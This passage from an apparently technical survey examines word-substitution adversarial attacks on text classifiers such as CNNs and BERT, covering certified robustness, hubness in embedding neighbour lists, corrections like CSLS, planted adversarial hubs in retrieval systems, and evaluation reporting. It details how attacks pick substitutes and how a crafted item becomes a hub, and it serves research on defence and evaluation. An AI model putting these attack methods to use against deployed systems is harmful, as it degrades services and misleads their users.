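| Jia and colleagues | 8 nearest, within a distance (reportedly 0.5) | IMDb, CNN | 81% | 74.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | same | SNLI, summed word vectors | 79% | 72.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | all with cosine ≥ 0.8 | IMDb, CNN | 88.09% | 81.16% |
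| Ye and colleagues | same | IMDb, BERT | not given | 87.35% |
| Ye and colleagues | same | Amazon reviews, five labels | not given | 24.92% |
| *S-GBT* | 8 nearest, within 0.5 | Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 63.3% | not given |

The first and third rows can't be compared directly because the candidate rules differ. When Ye and colleagues ran the interval method under their own rule, its certified accuracy on IMDb was 79.74% rather than 74.2%. SAFER's lead under the same rule was therefore 1.4 points, and most of its apparent seven-point lead came from the change of setting.

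### Merging neighbours into one code

Another approach is to change the input so that substitutions have no effect. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) give nearby words the same code and train the classifier on the codes. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them can't change the label, because the classifier receives the same input.

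The program goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least. For each word without a code, it finds up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors. If any of them has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. The program then gives the word's code to every neighbour that doesn't have one yet.

An isolated word keeps its own code, so the method leaves it unchanged. In a crowded region, many words share the code of one frequent word. A frequent hub's code could be assigned to especially many words, because the hub is on so many neighbour lists.

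A word with two meanings can also cause unrelated words to share a code. Suppose that "terrible" is close to "bad", "bad" to "poor" and "poor" to "needy", but no other pair is within the limit. If the program starts with "bad", it gives "bad", "terrible" and "poor" the same code. When it reaches "needy", it copies the code "poor" already has, so the classifier can't tell "needy" from "terrible". If the program started with "terrible" and then went to "needy", it would give one code to "terrible" and "bad" and another to "poor" and "needy". The classifier could then tell "needy" from "terrible", but a swap of "bad" for "poor" would still change its input.

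Jia and colleagues calculated what would happen if every such chain were merged completely. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 would fall into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words, or 49% of the vocabulary, had no neighbours. Only about 6,500 words would be in groups of a useful size.

A classifier that merges every chain is perfectly robust to the permitted substitutions, but less accurate. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) found that grouping all substitutes gave 71.3% accuracy on IMDb both with and without an attack. The synonym encoding of Wang, Jin and colleagues loses much less accuracy. The same CNN scored 86.8% on unaltered reviews with the encoding and 88.7% without it. The encoding gives many frequent words their own codes early, which breaks the chains and prevents a giant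 group from forming.

Synonym encoding gives some neighbours different codes. Yang and colleagues give the example of "substantial", which belongs to two sets of synonyms but can have only one code, so swapping it with a word from the other set still changes the model's input. They also report lower robustness for synonym encoding than its inventors did, and attribute this to letting the attack use eight neighbours per word instead of four. With BERT on IMDb, accuracy under the genetic attack was 70.5% in their test and 89.3% in the original, although the two tests also used different samples of reviews.

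### Training on the space between substitutes

Dong and colleagues keep the words separate and train the classifier on the convex hull of each word's substitutes. This is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains the vectors of the word and all its candidates. Every point in it is a weighted average of those vectors:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_mv_m, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

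With one candidate the hull is a line segment, and with two it is usually a triangle. In the interval example, the triangle leaves out the corner (1, 3) that prevented certification. The lowest score in the triangle is 0.5, the same as the lowest score among the real words.

During training, the program searches each hull for the weights that disrupt the classifier most, with a penalty that keeps the resulting point close to a real word. It then adjusts the classifier to give the same answer at that point as on the original text. In a crowded region, the classifier must learn to give similar answers across a large hull. For an isolated word, the hull is a single point, so there is nothing to search and the classifier can rely on that word as heavily as before.

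Hulls don't chain words together as merged codes do. In the example with four words, the hull around "terrible" contains "bad" but doesn't extend to "needy". This probably helps explain why the method keeps more accuracy than complete merging. With hulls, accuracy is 82.5% on unaltered IMDb reviews and 79.0% under the genetic attack.

That 79.0% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack can miss a successful substitution. It is not certified, since the search during training can also miss the worst point. The interval method's 74.2% is a lower bound, so the higher figure doesn't show that the method is more robust.

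### Certified because nothing can change

All three ways of certifying a text treat an isolated word as fixed, so certified accuracy can rise simply because the candidate sets are small. If no word had a candidate, every correctly labelled text would be certified. The ordinary CNN of Jia and colleagues, which labels 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, would have a certified accuracy of 89%, compared with 74.2% for their robustly trained CNN under real candidate sets.

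The effect is large well before that extreme. In the earlier example of a text with three influential words, a perfect certificate would cover the texts on which the attack fails. For the same classifier, that is 65% of texts when coverage is 0.27 and 17% when it is 0.9.

Training for certification can make this worse, because a classifier can improve its score by relying on words that an attacker isn't allowed to replace. Jia and colleagues noticed this problem with words missing from the counter-fitted table. They call relying on such words "a valid way to achieve high certified accuracy" but not a valid robustness strategy in general, and they deleted these words from the IMDb reviews. Some of the incentive remains, because about half of the words left in the vocabulary also had no neighbours. How much the classifier used them is unknown, and depends on how often they occur in reviews.

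To interpret a robustness figure, a reader needs to know whether it comes from a proof or a failed attack, and whether it counts all test texts or only those the model classified correctly before any substitution. The rule for choosing candidate words matters just as much, including k, the distance limit, the table of vectors and whether the vectors were scaled to length 1. Papers should also report clean accuracy, because certified accuracy can never exceed it.

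It would be most useful to report the number of texts each certificate covers and the share of words in the text that have candidates. Researchers could then report certified accuracy separately for texts with no replaceable words, a few, and many. If most of the certified texts are in the first two groups, the overall figure is weak evidence of robustness. Researchers could also delete the isolated words and measure accuracy again. A large drop would suggest that the classifier depends on words for which the certificate covers no substitutions.

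## Can the skew be reduced or allowed for?

Researchers in translation and search have several ways to correct neighbour lists for hubness, most of which need only the similarities between words. These corrections can help with hubs because they change which words get onto a list, but they can't help with isolated words because they don't create synonyms.

### Four corrections

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the mean vector c from every word vector. Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, then measure similarity by the dot product:

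sim(x, y) = (x − c) · (y − c)

Subtracting the mean vector from every word vector makes each word's average dot product with the whole vocabulary zero, so words that point towards the mean lose their advantage. Words near the mean also end up with short vectors, which keeps their dot products small.

Suzuki and colleagues tested centring on 1,000 artificial points in ten clusters. Afterwards, no point appeared on more than 33 of the lists of ten nearest neighbours, and the share of neighbours from a point's own cluster rose from 22.7% to 31.6%.

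Centring does not change Euclidean distances, so an attack that accepts every word within a distance of 0.5 would have the same candidates as before. An attack with a cosine limit of 0.7 would need a new limit, because the dot products of centred vectors are on a different scale.

Mutual proximity works on distances instead. Flexer and Schnitzer, in *Can Shared Nearest Neighbors Reduce Hubness in High-Dimensional Spaces?*, describe it as a way to repair the one-sided neighbour relations that hubs create. It gives two words a high score only if each is close by the other's standards:

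MP(x, y) = share of the other words z for which d(x, z) > d(x, y) and d(y, z) > d(x, y)

In the five-word example from the first section, the hub H has a mutual proximity of 1 with P, 2/3 with Q and 1/3 with R. By plain distance, H was the nearest neighbour of both Q and R. By mutual proximity, P ties with H as the closest word to Q, and H, P and Q tie as the closest to R. The outlying word Z has a mutual proximity of 0 with every other word.

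The reversed ranking of Dinu and colleagues starts from the other end. Normally a program takes a query x and ranks all the possible answers by their similarity to it. Here it takes each possible answer y, ranks all the queries by their similarity to y, and notes the position of x. It then chooses the answer with the lowest value of

rank of x for y − cos(x, y)

The cosine only breaks ties, because unequal ranks differ by at least 1. A hub may be similar to thousands of queries, but only one of them can rank first for it, so the method scores the hub below any answer for which the query ranks higher. The method needs many queries at once, because a single query ranks first for every answer and the result is the ordinary nearest neighbour.

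The fourth correction is cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced it for matching words between two languages:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r is a word's mean cosine similarity to its k nearest neighbours, which in translation are words from the other language. It is high in crowded regions and low in sparse ones.

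Suppose a query has an r of 0.50 and two words compete to be its nearest neighbour.

| Word | Cosine with query | r | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.40 − 0.50 − 0.65 = 0.25 |
| Specific word | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.32 − 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.37 |

The hub has the higher cosine, but CSLS ranks the specific word first. The hub's cosine lead is only 0.04, and to stay ahead under CSLS it would need a lead of more than 0.10, half the difference between the two words' values of r. The query's r is the same in both rows, so it doesn't affect the order. It matters only when a program compares scores across queries, for example by applying one CSLS threshold to the whole vocabulary.

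CSLS uses the crowding around a word as a proxy for hubness. It could therefore miss a hub that is far from all its neighbours but is still the closest word to many outlying words.

### How well the corrections work

The best evidence comes from word translation. In each of the tests below, a program converted a word's vector into another language's vector space and looked for the nearest word there. The table gives the percentage of correct translations.

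| Test | Plain nearest neighbour | Corrected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian, 5,000 training pairs | 30.3 | 37.7 | Reversed ranking |
| English to Italian, 20,000 training pairs | 25.1 | 37.9 | Reversed ranking |
| English to Spanish | 77.4 | 81.4 | CSLS |
| English to Russian | 47.0 | 51.7 | CSLS |
| English to Chinese | 40.6 | 42.7 | CSLS |
| English to Esperanto | 22.1 | 29.3 | CSLS |

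The first two rows are from Dinu and colleagues, whose gains were largest for words of medium and low frequency. Extra training pairs made the plain method worse, probably because they included rarer words with noisier vectors, but they didn't harm the corrected method. The date 11/09/2002, one of the hubs among their Italian entries, was among the 20 nearest neighbours of 110 English words before reversed ranking and 24 after it.

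Conneau and colleagues tested six language pairs in both directions, and CSLS improved the results in every case, by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. The results were essentially the same with k set to 5, 10 or 50. A value of 10 is still standard, as in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), which studies African languages. But CSLS isn't always worth using. *ADELT* (2023) describes a system that translates program code between deep-learning frameworks. Its developers compared CSLS with plain cosine for matching keywords and decided against CSLS.

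These gains would probably be smaller in an attack, because most attacks search from a word's own vector, which produces much smaller hubs than translation does.

In *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, Feldbauer and Flexer (2018) tested twelve methods on 50 data sets. They measured the skewness of N_10 and how often a point's neighbours predicted its class correctly. Mutual proximity and local scaling did well on both measures. Local scaling, which resembles CSLS, divides the distance between two points by a measure of how far each is from its own neighbours. Mutual proximity raised the average share of neighbour relations that were mutual from 50% to 73%. Centring had mixed results and helped mainly with text, perhaps because subtracting one overall mean does little about hubs at the centres of separate clusters.

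Lower skewness doesn't guarantee better neighbours. One of the twelve methods, which scores two points by the number of neighbours they share, reduced hubness but made the predictions worse, so its new neighbours were less alike in meaning than the old ones. A corrected embedding table therefore needs a check on the quality of its neighbours as well as on N_k.

The benefits also depend on how much hubness there is to begin with. Feldbauer and Flexer found only small improvements in data sets whose skewness was below about 1.2. None of the studies discussed so far reports the skewness of counter-fitted vectors, so the first step would be to measure it.

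Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. On 10,000 points, exact mutual proximity took Feldbauer and Flexer 1,382 seconds on one processor core, and local scaling took four seconds. If these times grow according to their formulas, exact mutual proximity would take about four and a half days on the 65,713 words of the counter-fitted table, and local scaling would take about three minutes. A researcher would need to run either method only once per table.

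Hubness correction also helps with vectors for whole texts. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen combined mutual proximity with a step they call f-norm. In each dimension, f-norm replaces the texts' values with random draws from a normal distribution, keeping their rank order. It then scales every vector to length 1. This imitates the one kind of simulated data that had no hubs under cosine similarity.

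They tried the combination on four ready-made models and a collection of newsgroup messages, predicting each message's topic from its neighbours. In the model with the highest skewness, the skewness fell from 11.53 to 1.98 and the error rate fell from 29.5% to 27.2%. Across the four models, the error rate fell by 7% to 9% of its original value. On two other collections, where skewness started at only about 2, the error rate hardly changed.

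Mutual proximity on its own left some large hubs in place. The newsgroup collection contains 268 messages that are empty or consist only of spaces. In one model, ten of these were each on more than 100 neighbour lists both before and after the correction. The skewness rose from 8.79 to 20.98, although the neighbour lists as a whole became more even. Junk entries in a vocabulary might also remain hubs after the correction, and deleting them before the search would be simpler than correcting for them.

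Nielsen and Hansen judged neighbours by whether they shared a topic, which is a much looser standard than synonymy. By that standard, "excellent" and "terrible" could be good neighbours in a review, but an attack can't fairly swap one for the other.

### Would an attack benefit?

No published word-substitution attack appears to use these corrections to choose its candidates. The survey by Roth and colleagues lists plain k-nearest-neighbour search among the common methods, and later definitions, such as that of Yang and colleagues, add a distance limit but no correction for hubs. It is therefore unknown whether a correction would improve the substitutes or change a model's reported vulnerability.

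The effect of re-ranking would depend on the attack's rules. At a cosine limit of 0.9, a list of 50 already holds nearly every neighbour within the limit, so re-ranking would change almost nothing. It could matter much more for an attack like that of Yu and colleagues, which takes a fixed number of nearest words with no distance limit.

Even then, the correction has to cover the whole vocabulary. Many attacks try every candidate on a list and keep the most damaging one, so reordering the same 50 words would make no difference. The correction has to change which words are on the list, for example by replacing a hub in 20th place with a better word from 80th place.

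The word that takes a hub's place in the list might not be a better substitute, because most of the nearest neighbours that Chiang and Lee counted were neither synonyms nor other forms of the original word. A direct test would be to repeat their count on lists ranked by CSLS and see whether the number of synonyms rises.

A correction could also make a classifier look more vulnerable. CSLS raises the scores of words in sparse regions. If many of these words are rare, the attack would have more of the unfamiliar words that some classifiers handle badly. To isolate this effect, researchers would need to compare the substitutes' frequencies before and after the correction.

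### Isolated words and adaptive thresholds

Re-ranking can't give an isolated word a synonym while the original cosine threshold stays in place, so it can't raise coverage. If the nearest word to a surname has a cosine of 0.4 and the attack requires 0.7, the surname has no candidates, however the words are ranked. Re-ranking can lower coverage if the program picks the top k words by the corrected score and then applies the cosine threshold, because the corrected score may push a word's only close neighbour out of the top k.

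To raise coverage from the same table, an attack has to accept more distant words. It could do so only where words are sparse, by letting the threshold depend on local density. Wang and colleagues use the same radius, 0.5, for every word. One version of local scaling suggests an alternative, in which y is a candidate for x if

d(x, y) ≤ t × √(μ(x) μ(y))

where μ is a word's mean distance to its k nearest neighbours and t is a constant. Let t be 1 and all vectors have length 1.

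| Region | μ of both words | Largest distance allowed | Equivalent cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Sparse | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Words in the crowded region keep the usual limit, while those in the sparse region can now have substitutes at a cosine of 0.5. That is far below the 0.9 that Morris and colleagues chose from human judgements. The closest word available isn't necessarily a synonym, and a name or technical term may have no synonym anywhere in the table.

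This rule also leaves some words without candidates. If an isolated word has a μ of 1.0 and its nearest neighbour, in a tight cluster, has a μ of 0.5, the limit is 0.71, and the neighbour may well be further away than that. A limit based only on the first word's μ would always admit at least one candidate, because a word's nearest neighbour can't be further away than the average of its k nearest. Every word in the table would then have a candidate, as in attacks that take a fixed number of neighbours, but the quality of the substitutes would suffer for the same words as in those attacks.

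An adaptive threshold is therefore reasonable for testing how a classifier responds to unusual words, but not for testing how it responds to synonyms. To find synonyms for isolated words, a second source such as WordNet or a masked language model is more promising, provided that the attack then checks that each substitute preserves the meaning.

### Hubs made on purpose

Researchers have tested corrections for natural hubs on a harder problem in search systems, where an attacker can add an item designed to be a hub. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang and colleagues showed that a single altered image could be the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries. The largest natural hub in the same collection was the top result for 102.

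They then applied a correction that lowers the scores of items that are close to many typical queries. The share of queries for which the planted image came first fell from 85.1% to zero. But the correction largely failed against hubs aimed at a single concept, which still came first for 95.3% of the related queries they targeted, down from 100%. Such a hub is close to few of the typical queries, so the correction barely lowers its scores.

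Two detectors from 2026 look for planted items directly. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* reports that inspecting the most suspicious 0.2% of a collection finds 90% of them, and inspecting 0.4% finds them all. In a test where harmless hubs could also rank as suspicious, a scan of the whole collection put none of the single-topic hubs in the top ten. A scan limited to queries on the targeted topic found them all.

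*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) describes a check on each document before it enters the collection. In the main test, the check caught every effective planted hub and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary documents. Adding separate checks for each topic did not improve the results. Pathak and Sharma suggest that topics overlap so much in the vectors they studied that a hub for one topic also stands out overall, and that topic checks would help only where a topic is well separated from the rest. The check also flagged 86% of natural hubs, so a high count is not enough to tell whether someone made a hub on purpose.

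The natural hubs in a vocabulary may also be confined to one region, and a correction based on the whole vocabulary could miss them for a similar reason.

### What an evaluation can report

Researchers can also leave the table unchanged and report how uneven the supply of candidates was. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) states in its definition of an attack that a word's set of substitutes can be empty, but a success rate alone doesn't show how often this happens. Four additional results would make success rates much easier to interpret, and the attack program already has most of the data for them.

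The first is coverage, the share of words in the test texts that still have a candidate after all the filters. Without it, readers could mistake a shortage of candidates for robustness. Coverage of the influential words would be more informative. TextFooler and similar attacks already rank the words of each text by influence, so researchers could report how many of the top five had a candidate.

Coverage doesn't distinguish a word with one candidate from a word with 50, so the distribution of candidate-set sizes is needed too. An average can hide large differences. Suppose one attack has five candidates for every word, while another has 50 for one word in ten and none for the rest. Both average five, but the second can't replace nine words in ten. The share of words with no candidates, the median and the 90th percentile would show the difference and help readers judge whether a new search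 algorithm had enough candidates to search.

The third result is the success rate among attackable texts, meaning those with at least one replaceable word. Suppose an attack on 1,000 correctly classified texts succeeds on 210 and finds no replaceable word in 400. The usual success rate is 21%, but the rate among the 600 attackable texts is 35%. Reporting both figures prevents readers from counting the 400 untested texts as evidence of robustness. The 35% figure shouldn't replace the usual rate, because attackable texts may differ from the others in length or subject. It also hides differences in how many words the attack can replace in each text, which a breakdown by that number would show.

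Finally, researchers can repeat the attack at several thresholds, such as cosines of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With only one threshold, readers can easily mistake the success rate for a fixed property of the model. If one model does better than another at all four, the ranking doesn't depend on the exact threshold. If it does better at 0.9 but worse at 0.7, neither result alone justifies calling it more robust. Human ratings of a sample of substitutes at each threshold would show where the attack stops preserving meaning, so that readers don't take high success rates at loose thresholds as failures on true synonyms.

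The thresholds need a common unit, and cosine is convenient because counter-fitted vectors usually have length 1, according to Morris and colleagues. They also note that some attacks use "mean-squared error" to mean squared Euclidean distance. This supports reading the 0.5 in the *TextAttack* settings as a squared distance, equivalent to a cosine of 0.75, rather than an unsquared distance, equivalent to 0.875. Stating every threshold as a cosine would prevent readers from treating two different rules as the same because both use 0.5.
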